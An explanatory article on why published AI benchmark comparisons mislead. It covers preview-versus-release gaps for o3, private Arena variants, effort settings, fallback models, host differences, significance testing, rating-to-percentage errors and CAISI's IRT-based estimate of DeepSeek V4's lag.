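OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, four months before releasing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that it scored 25.2% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The next-best model had scored about 2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it used a lot of computation on each problem.

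Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, quotes Epoch AI as saying the score might be lower because OpenAI had used a more powerful harness, more computing power, or an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems instead of 290.

The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The released o3 solved 10% of 290 problems, or 29. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, it would have solved only 16% of that set.

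There is better evidence that the model itself had changed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that had tested the preview, reported in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that OpenAI had told it that the released o3 was a different model and that customers couldn't get as much computing per question as the preview had used.

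OpenAI's December results included a lower score that matched what Epoch AI later found, but outsiders could not tell how OpenAI had reached the higher one. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, suggested that OpenAI had used some combination of tools, a harness, majority voting and extreme amounts of computing power. He was "pretty sure" that the public could not get that performance.

The December score was also a poor guide to which OpenAI model to use for mathematics. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the smaller o4-mini scored 15% to 19% in Epoch AI's tests, and that o3-mini also beat o3.

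Neither o3 score is comparable with current scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose but rankings stayed similar, and that Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set.

ARC Prize's own tests show a similar drop from preview to release. Its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark consists of abstract reasoning puzzles.

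| Version of o3 | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | High compute | 88% |
| Preview | Low compute | 76% |
| Released | High effort | 61% |
| Released | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released | Low effort | 41% |

The words "low" and "high" meant different things for the two versions. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* puts the preview's low setting at $200 per task and the released model's high setting at $0.50. At those settings, the preview scored 15 points more at 400 times the price. The preview's high setting scored another 12 points and, according to ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), used 172 times as much computing as its low setting.

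Compute may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI said that the preview was trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released model was not directly trained on it. ARC Prize also had to choose a number of samples for the preview, as well as a reasoning effort, so the preview apparently combined several attempts.

The released model's score at the high-effort setting was hard to obtain. In April, o3 answered only 37 of 100 puzzles at that setting and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as failures would have given a score of about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the puzzles it answered first tended to be easier. The 61% score comes from a later test.

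### Llama 4 on the Arena

People had to wait for o3, and the model they got was weaker than the preview. By contrast, the leaderboard variant and the public version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on the same day, 5 April 2025. In its announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), Meta reported an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second. The downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd when the Arena added it a week later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

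In the more than 2,000 contests that the Arena published, the variant wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It dropped from second to fifth in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. The Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had disclosed that the variant was experimental, but a reader could easily have taken that to mean an early copy of the released model.

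The fall of 30 places makes the difference look larger than it was. The Decoder notes that ratings on the board were often very close, and that even an older Qwen model ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the month before the launch, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. A company could see how each variant did, publish the best score and withhold the others. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

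### Why the best of several variants gets an inflated rating

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If Cohere had published only the higher rating, the model would have gained several places by luck.

The average gain from doing this is easy to calculate. If the 20 points are a 95% margin, the standard error of each rating is about 10 points (20 ÷ 1.96). Suppose a company tests several equally good variants and publishes the highest rating. If the errors follow a bell curve, the published rating will be too high by this much on average:

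inflation = standard error × expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve

| Variants tested (N) | Expected maximum | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 23 points |

A 20-point lead means voters would prefer a model's answer about 53% of the time, so the distortion represents a small difference in quality. It can still change the order at the top of a close ranking.

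Real variants also differ in quality. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the measurement error is still 10. The highest-scoring of 27 variants would score about 45 points above the average, with about 36 of those points real and 9 due to luck. If the company releases a different variant, its customers don't get the 36 points either. This is why switching models matters more in Meta's case than luck in the ratings.

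*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports larger gains in its simulations, but the numbers in its text are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

### The Arena's reply and its new rules

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from LMArena (the Arena's name at the time), objects that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. The criticism is fair because doubling the spread doubles the gain. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives nearly the same figure for 50 variants if the margin of error is 10 points instead of 20.

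LMArena also argued that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive. New votes are free of the bias because the company chose its variant before they came in. If half the votes behind a rating are new, about half the inflation remains.

LMArena's response to the experiment with identical copies is less convincing. It pointed out that the two margins of error overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only its best result benefits from that noise.

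The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

Private testing can also help a company train for the leaderboard, because it provides examples of what visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

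The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) address the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a public score for a model just before releasing it must confirm in writing that the model it submits is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. If the votes came before release, Arena labels the score preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

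Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to go further by publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting each company to a small number of variants at a time, such as three. The 2026 rules still allow multiple private variants, and the Arena shares those results only with the developer. A company can therefore still choose the variant whose style voters like best, although it now has to release that variant if it wants to keep the score.

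### Effort settings and price

Even a released model rarely has a single score, because most leading models offer several levels of reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at all five of the model's reasoning settings.

| Effort | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium (the default) | 52 | 6.6 |
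| High | 55 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 |

Astra's headline score is 57, but a customer who doesn't change the effort setting gets a model that scores 52. At low effort, Astra scores about the same as the median model in its price range, which gets 44. Going from high to maximum effort adds two points and takes more than twice as long. Artificial Analysis puts the cost per task at $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at maximum.

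A table that lists one model at maximum effort and its rival at the default can therefore create a lead of several points. Matching the labels isn't enough, because each company decides what "maximum" means for its own models. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index and cost $26.54 per task, more than four times as much as Astra, which scored 57. Fable is the stronger model on this index if price doesn't matter. A buyer with a fixed budget would need to compare the two at settings where they cost about the same.

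ARC Prize argues that every score should be reported with its cost, because developers can raise accuracy by using more computing. It calls accuracy figures without costs "marketing, not science". That goes a little too far, since a very expensive result can still show that a model can do a task, and prices may fall later. Price is also only a rough measure of computing, because companies set their own profit margins. But a reader who sees the cost can at least tell whether a record score came from a system that customers are likely to buy.

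### When a second model answers

Some services pass certain questions to a different model. Claude Fable 5, for example, uses classifiers to screen prompts for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and flagged prompts can go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In Anthropic's own apps, this fallback was automatic, but developers using Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface had to turn it on. In June 2026, testers disagreed about how to score Fable 5.

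The change of model was easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's Claude Code recorded the change in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

Artificial Analysis (2026) included the fallback answers and ranked Fable 5 first, with an index score of 64.9. Opus 4.8 supplied the fallback answers on about 8% of the tasks, mostly scientific questions. Anthropic's own figure for fallbacks was under 5% of sessions, but that describes ordinary customers, who may ask fewer scientific questions than a benchmark contains.

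On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53%, with its fallback model, Opus 4.8, answering 9% of the questions. If all those answers had counted as failures, the score could have been as low as 44%, assuming Opus 4.8 got every one of them right. Opus 4.8 scored a little under 46% on the whole exam, so a more likely loss is about 4 points, which would leave Fable 5 ahead.

In Vals AI's tests, counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 down 92 places on GPQA Diamond but lowered its overall index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Fallback can therefore determine a model's ranking in one field even when it barely affects a broad average.

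Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, reports separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed without falling back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. When the fallback tasks were included, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%. The fallback to Opus lowered Fable 5's overall score, but Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 either way.

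Some government tests try to measure what the underlying model could do without its safeguards. A score with the fallback doesn't show this, and neither does a score that counts refusals as failures. A separate score for the tasks that Fable 5 handled without the fallback gives a better idea of its ability, but only on subjects that don't trigger the classifiers. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so even a correct score can go out of date while the model's name stays the same.

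A model can also top a ranking when nobody can use it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but in mid-June Artificial Analysis (2026) still listed it first on a new version of the index, with a score of 60 and a note that it was "currently unavailable". The highest-scoring model customers could use was Opus 4.8, with 56. Fallback was still in use in September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it supplied about 4% of Fable 5.1's output on the index.

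### The same open model from different hosts

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but most customers pay a hosting company to run it. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest 32 times through each of several hosts, always requesting high effort. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the median scores.

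| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks and four others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |

Azure first scored 13.3 points below the best results, or four problems out of 30. That is larger than the single-attempt gap between OpenAI's o3-mini-high and xAI's Grok 3 on the same contest. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running old software that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure's score rose to 93.3%. Another host, CompactifAI, scored 36.7%, probably because it sells heavily compressed versions of models.

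Epoch AI found similar problems when it ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and kept everything else the same. Some hosts rejected requests when they received too many, cut answers short, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. One model scored the same at all three effort levels on Amazon's service because the effort setting wasn't getting through from OpenRouter, the intermediary for the requests.

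Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it doesn't normally do in its published benchmark results, so the gaps between hosts are larger than a careful tester would report. A less careful tester might not notice that anything had gone wrong, especially with a new model. Epoch AI found that hosts ran the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and new models are the ones people most want to compare.

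This can distort comparisons between countries as well as companies. Most of the models in Epoch AI's experiment were GLM, Qwen and Kimi models, which come from Chinese developers. If a tester runs them through a faulty host but gets an American model directly from its developer, the American lead will look too large. The developer's own service is a useful reference for an open model, but testers with private questions may not want to send those questions to the developer. They can run a public benchmark through another host and check that the score matches the one from the developer's service before using that host for the private test.

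## Testing whether a gap is larger than chance

Even when two models have the same tools, suitable prompts and the same number of attempts, a two-point gap between their scores could be due to chance. A reader can check this by hand, using only the two scores and the number of questions.

### Two kinds of luck

Chance can affect the gap between two models' scores in two ways. A test contains a small sample of the questions its makers could have written, and another sample might have suited the other model better. A model can also get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first effect data noise and the second prediction noise.

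NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarises a publication by the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. A claim that model A did better on these particular questions has to allow only for luck in the answers, but a claim that A is better at science also has to allow for luck in the choice of questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider set.

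### The standard error

The standard error measures how much a score typically moves by chance. If a model answers each question once, the formula below covers both kinds of luck:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 90% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 198, which is about 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 86% to 94%.

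The gap between two independent scores is less certain than either score. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the scores' squared standard errors, which is √(2.1² + 2.1²), or 3.0 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 5.9 points, so a gap smaller than that could plausibly be due to chance.

If a test only counts measured gaps of at least 6 points, it will miss a true 6-point difference about half the time, because luck will push the measured gap below 6. For the test to detect a difference four times in five, the true gap would have to be about 8.4 points.

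AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that solves 26 scores 86.7%, with a standard error of 6.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 12 points either way. OpenAI's o3-mini-high led Grok 3 by 9.3 points on single attempts at AIME 2025. That gap is well within the range of chance, because two independent single runs would need to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

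The formula also works less well on short tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that it suits benchmarks with thousands of questions but usually makes scores on small, specialised ones look too certain. For a model that solves all 30 problems on a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives in the software library *evalci* (2026), runs from about 89% to 100%.

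Finally, n should count only independent questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while allowing for the repetition gave 1.62.

### What more runs can do

Running a test again reduces the luck in a model's answers but not the luck in which questions were chosen. Wang found that a simple curve describes how models' success rates vary from question to question. If that curve holds, each kind of luck contributes about half the variance (the standard error squared) of a single-run score. The table applies this to a score of 90% on GPQA Diamond.

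| Runs per question | Standard error | Result if every answer counts as a new question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 1.0 point |
| 32 | 1.5 points | 0.4 points |

The last column shows a common mistake. Liquid AI's five runs produce 990 answers, but using 990 in the formula would count five answers to one question as five separate questions. Epoch AI says testers usually run benchmarks like this 8 to 32 times. Those runs are worthwhile, but even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of about 1.5 points for anyone generalising beyond the 198 questions.

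### Comparing models question by question

Hard questions tend to be hard for every model, so when two models take the same test, some of the chance variation in their scores is shared. Comparing their answers question by question removes that shared variation.

Suppose models A and B get the same result, right or wrong, on 188 of the 198 GPQA questions. Only the other ten help show which model is better. A alone is right on seven of them and B alone on three, which puts A ahead by four questions, or 2.0 percentage points. If the models were equally good, each of the ten would be like a coin toss, and ten tosses split 7–3 or more unevenly about 34% of the time. This calculation is called the sign test, and it gives a p-value of 0.34, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05 for statistical significance.

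| Split of the ten questions | A's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7–3 | 2.0 points | 0.34 |
| 8–2 | 3.0 points | 0.11 |
| 9–1 | 4.0 points | 0.02 |

With a 9–1 split, a 4-point lead is significant, although it would fall short of the 6 points needed when only the two scores are known. If the models instead disagreed on 40 questions and split them 24–16, the same 4-point lead would have a p-value of 0.27. As a rough rule, the lead, counted in questions, should be at least twice the square root of the number of disagreements.

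*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied four such tests to seven pairs of scores from small open models. The two scores in each pair were within 2 points of each other. For six of the pairs, none of the tests showed a significant difference. For the seventh, one test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054. These results are practically the same evidence, so it would be a mistake to report a lead based on the first and a tie based on the second.

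These tests need question-level results, which launch tables omit. Wang found that, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the standard error of the gap was about the same as that of one model's score when both answered the same questions once. A reader without question-level results can therefore estimate the standard error of one model's score and check whether the gap is more than twice as large.

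| Test | Questions | Score | Gap needed, independent scores | Gap needed, Wang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 87% | 17 points | 12 points |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 74% | 11 points | 8 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 90% | 6 points | 4 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80% | 5 points | 3.5 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 60% | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |

In September 2026, Meta's 1.7-point lead over Google on DeepSWE was far too small to rule out chance. Its 8-point lead over Anthropic was borderline, though Anthropic's five runs slightly reduce the gap needed. Fable 5.1's 7.8-point lead over Astra on Humanity's Last Exam was much too large to be chance. Baack and colleagues name GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025 among the few benchmarks that many developers report. That makes them the easiest to use for comparisons, but they are also among the least precise.

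Combining both methods helps most. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that comparing question by question and averaging many runs reduces the gap needed from 12 points to between 2 and 4. Miller's example is less optimistic. It has 198 questions of widely varying difficulty, and asks how large a true difference must be for a question-by-question test to detect it four times in five. Going from one run to ten reduces the answer from 13.2 points to 7.5. (The calculation contains a small slip, and Miller's own assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8.)

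### Near the top of the scale

As scores approach 100%, the standard error shrinks, but so does the room for one model to beat another. Suppose a model gets 193 of the 198 GPQA questions right. A rival with a perfect score would do better on only five questions, which gives a p-value of 0.06, so no model could beat the first one by a statistically significant margin with a single run each.

In a ranking, first and second place look equally far apart whether the gap is 10 points or 0.1. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the top five models on SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other in data up to March 2026. Only six or seven tasks out of 500 separated first place from fifth. The same models were spread over 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, so their similar coding scores did not mean they were similar in other areas.

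Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems achievable. They found saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks. Their index uses the square root of the number of questions, so it treats a 198-question test as if it had 14. This makes models look more alike, so the exact share should be read with some caution. Using the full number of questions barely changed which benchmarks looked most saturated, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

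### Bold type and first place

Miller observes that developers usually put the best score in bold without testing whether the lead is significant. This problem gets worse as more tests are added to the table. If two equally good models take ten independent tests, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a significant gap by luck, the chance of at least one such gap is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A simple correction is to divide the cut-off by the number of tests, which here means requiring a p-value below 0.005. For independent scores near 90% on a test the size of GPQA Diamond, this raises the required gap from 5.9 to 8.5 points. A reader who picks the most impressive of ten rows should apply the stricter cut-off, even if the publisher reported every test it ran.

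Counting bold scores can also identify the wrong winner. In a hypothetical example from Miller, one model leads on two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and its rival leads on the third by 2.5 points. Only the rival's lead is statistically significant, because that test has 5,000 questions.

Choosing the top model on a single leaderboard creates the same upward bias as publishing the best of several private variants. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias on SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly re-ranked all 173 entries on a smaller random set of tasks and measured how far each new winner's score exceeded its score on the full test. After scaling the result to 500 tasks, they concluded that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high.

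That is a small correction, but most new records are small too. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. When Xu and colleagues drew new sets of tasks, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-placed entry came first 26.4% of the time. They put 13 entries in the top tier. 500 tasks are too few to put these entries in order, though they may still differ in ability.

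The correction also worked on other benchmarks. Xu and colleagues used half of each benchmark's tasks to choose a winner and the other half to score it again. The winner's original score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73 points.

### Reading published error bars

Some developers publish error bars with their scores. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that these bars usually extend one standard error each way, often without a label, so readers have to guess what they mean. A one-standard-error bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value. If two of these bars just touch, the p-value for independent scores is about 0.16, so even when there is a visible space between the bars, the difference in scores can still be due to chance.

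Fronset's *When Is a Benchmark Lead Real?* makes the opposite mistake by recommending that any overlap between confidence intervals be called a tie. When two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, so the difference between two scores can be statistically significant even if their intervals overlap slightly. Calculating the uncertainty of the gap itself is safer.

An error bar may also cover only one source of chance variation. Arawjo quotes an Anthropic label, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and complains that it doesn't specify what the company calculated. Resampling answers within each problem would normally capture the chance variation in the answers but not in the choice of problems.

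Arawjo found only one report, from the evaluation group METR, whose error bars were 95% intervals. Arawjo also cites a count of 445 benchmark papers, 16% of which used any statistical test. Those are research papers, not launch posts, so the figure is only a rough guide to what developers do.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommends publishing the number of questions and the standard error with every score, and reporting question-by-question differences when comparing models. NIST adds that evaluators should state which kind of accuracy they are estimating. It also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and often gives narrower intervals, but requires more assumptions.

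### Errors that an interval doesn't cover

All these calculations account only for chance, not for a weaker harness, a lower effort setting or a grader that misreads one model's answers. More runs make a score more precise but don't remove these errors. When Microsoft Azure ignored the effort setting for gpt-oss-120b, the model's AIME score came out 13 points too low even though Artificial Analysis had run the test 32 times.

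Intervals calculated by resampling questions also miss grading errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions from documents, resampled its 41 questions 20,000 times to calculate its intervals. It warns that they leave out uncertainty about the grading, which can shift the scores. The audit publishes no ranking because almost every difference between labs on its hardest material was within sampling noise.

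## Turning scores into a lead in percent or months

When two scores are comparable and differ by more than chance would explain, people usually express the lead as a percentage or a number of months. Many public claims go wrong at this step, even when the scores are sound.

The best-known example is in Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. It states that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" and that the top US model leads by 2.7%. An AI-generated digest at Caixin Global (2026) shortened this to "near parity (2.7% gap)" and did not mention what the percentage measured.

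### Why a rating has no percentages

The 2.7% comes from Arena ratings, which depend on visitors' votes. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

Dividing one rating by another is meaningless because a rating of zero doesn't mean no ability. As in chess, only the differences between ratings affect the predicted results, and the people who run the system choose where the numbers start. They could add 1,000 to every rating without changing any prediction.

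| Ratings | US model | Chinese model | Difference | "Lead" in percent | How often voters prefer the US model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| With 1,000 added | 2,503 | 2,464 | 39 | 1.6% | 55.6% |
| With 1,000 subtracted | 503 | 464 | 39 | 8.4% | 55.6% |

The last column is the proper reading of the gap. If d is the difference in ratings, and ties are set aside, the formula is:

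chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

For 39 points this gives 55.6%, or about five votes for the American model to every four for the Chinese one.

Stanford HAI converts other Arena gaps in the same way, and the percentages make large gaps look small. In May 2023, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 174 points, which Stanford HAI reports as 15.2%, but voters would prefer the leader 73% of the time. A model 400 points above Dola-Seed would win 10 out of 11 votes, but its lead would be 27% by the same calculation.

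"Near parity" is still a fair description of a 56–44 split, but the votes measure which answers visitors prefer on questions they chose themselves. If both models can handle most of those questions, a large difference on harder work might hardly show up. Stanford HAI also warns, a few pages after giving the 2.7% figure, that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

Ordinary benchmark scores do have a real zero, but "percent better" is ambiguous for them too. Suppose one model gets 96% of the questions right and another gets 90%. The first is 6 percentage points ahead, has 6.7% more right answers and makes 60% fewer mistakes. A publisher can choose whichever figure sounds best, but none of the three measures how much more capable the model is.

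### Estimating ability from many tests

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, uses a method that avoids some of these problems. It is based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and it estimates the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. CAISI uses the simplest version, which has one formula:

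p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here p is the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the models' actual successes and failures.

Suppose model A solves 75% of a set of equally difficult tasks and model B solves 50%. A's odds of success are 3 to 1 and B's are even, so A's odds are three times as high. The difference between their abilities is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. CAISI rescales this difference so that tripling the odds is worth 200 points, which puts A 200 points ahead.

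Working with odds corrects a distortion in raw percentages. Going from 50% to 55% raises the odds of success by about a fifth, while going from 90% to 95% more than doubles them. The second improvement therefore counts for more, although both are 5 points. Item response theory (IRT) can also place models on one scale when some of them were not tested on every task.

The method gives each model a single ability score, so it can't represent a model that is strong in mathematics and weak at programming. CAISI's version also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. The zero point on its scale is arbitrary, like the Arena's, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any model's predicted chance of solving a task.

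### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and on 1 May it reported that V4 was about eight months behind the leading US models. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
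| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
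| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| | Estimated ability | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

Two of the nine are held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are not public. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language. The semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 contains abstract puzzles that ARC Prize has shown only to a limited number of outside parties. CAISI also selected the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, but they come from a platform that Arizona State University developed.

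Dividing 1,260 by 800 to conclude that GPT-5.5 is 57.5% better would repeat Stanford's mistake. The 460-point difference can be converted into odds instead. Every 200 points triples the odds, so 460 points multiplies them by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4, so its odds are about three times V4's.

| V4's chance of solving a task | Opus 4.6's chance | GPT-5.5's chance | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 |
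|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 58% | 48 points |
| 50% | 75% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 9 points |

The same difference in ability can thus produce a 9-point gap on an easy test and a 48-point gap on a hard one. This is another reason not to treat a gap in percentage points as the size of a lead.

CAISI converted points to months by plotting the abilities of the best US and Chinese models against their release dates and fitting a straight line to each country's models. The Chinese line is roughly eight months behind the American one. CAISI also describes V4 as performing similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, eight and a half months before V4.

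If GPT-5 is also near 800 on this scale, the American frontier rose by 460 points in those eight and a half months, or about 54 points a month. V4's 28-point margin of error then equals only about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests affects the estimated lead far more. CAISI read DeepSeek's own results as showing that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

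### Where the eight months come from

Most of the gap comes from three of the nine tests. V4 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 35 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and by an average of 4 points on the other six tests.

The gap with Opus 4.6 differs even more between the two sets of tests. V4 averages 16 points behind on those three tests and 0.7 points ahead on the other six. A reader who saw only the six would think V4 had caught up with Opus. DeepSeek's technical report includes none of the three. That largely explains why V4 is two months behind in one account and eight in the other.

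CAISI's weighting adds to the effect. CAISI weighted the five domains equally and divided each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks, so among these nine tests, the hacking challenges count three times as much as one mathematics contest. This is reasonable, because three similar contests shouldn't outweigh the whole of cybersecurity. But a different weighting would give a different lag, and someone who wanted a model for mathematics homework would find almost none.

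CAISI's results are consistent with DeepSeek having trained V4 to do well on public tests, but they don't establish it. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI also tested, has a similar profile. It scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 87% on GPQA Diamond, but only 41% on PortBench and 32% on the hacking challenges. Part of the explanation may be that the familiar tests have become too easy to separate a good model from an excellent one.

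### Objections to the evaluation

Outsiders can't check the held-out results. When CAISI published its evaluation, it had not yet released a full description of PortBench or of its statistical method. But keeping the tasks private makes them useful, because developers can't train on them. ARC-AGI-2 is less worrying than PortBench because a nonprofit outside the government maintains it.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI, the evaluator, likely has a political agenda because it is part of the US government. The article contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the American lead growing, with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which shows a roughly constant gap.

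CAISI took several steps that answer part of this criticism:

- It committed itself to the set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick them by their results.
- It ran V4 with the settings that DeepSeek recommends, including maximum reasoning.
- It reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score, to rule out a faulty installation.
- It gave all the models the same agent software and the same computing budgets.

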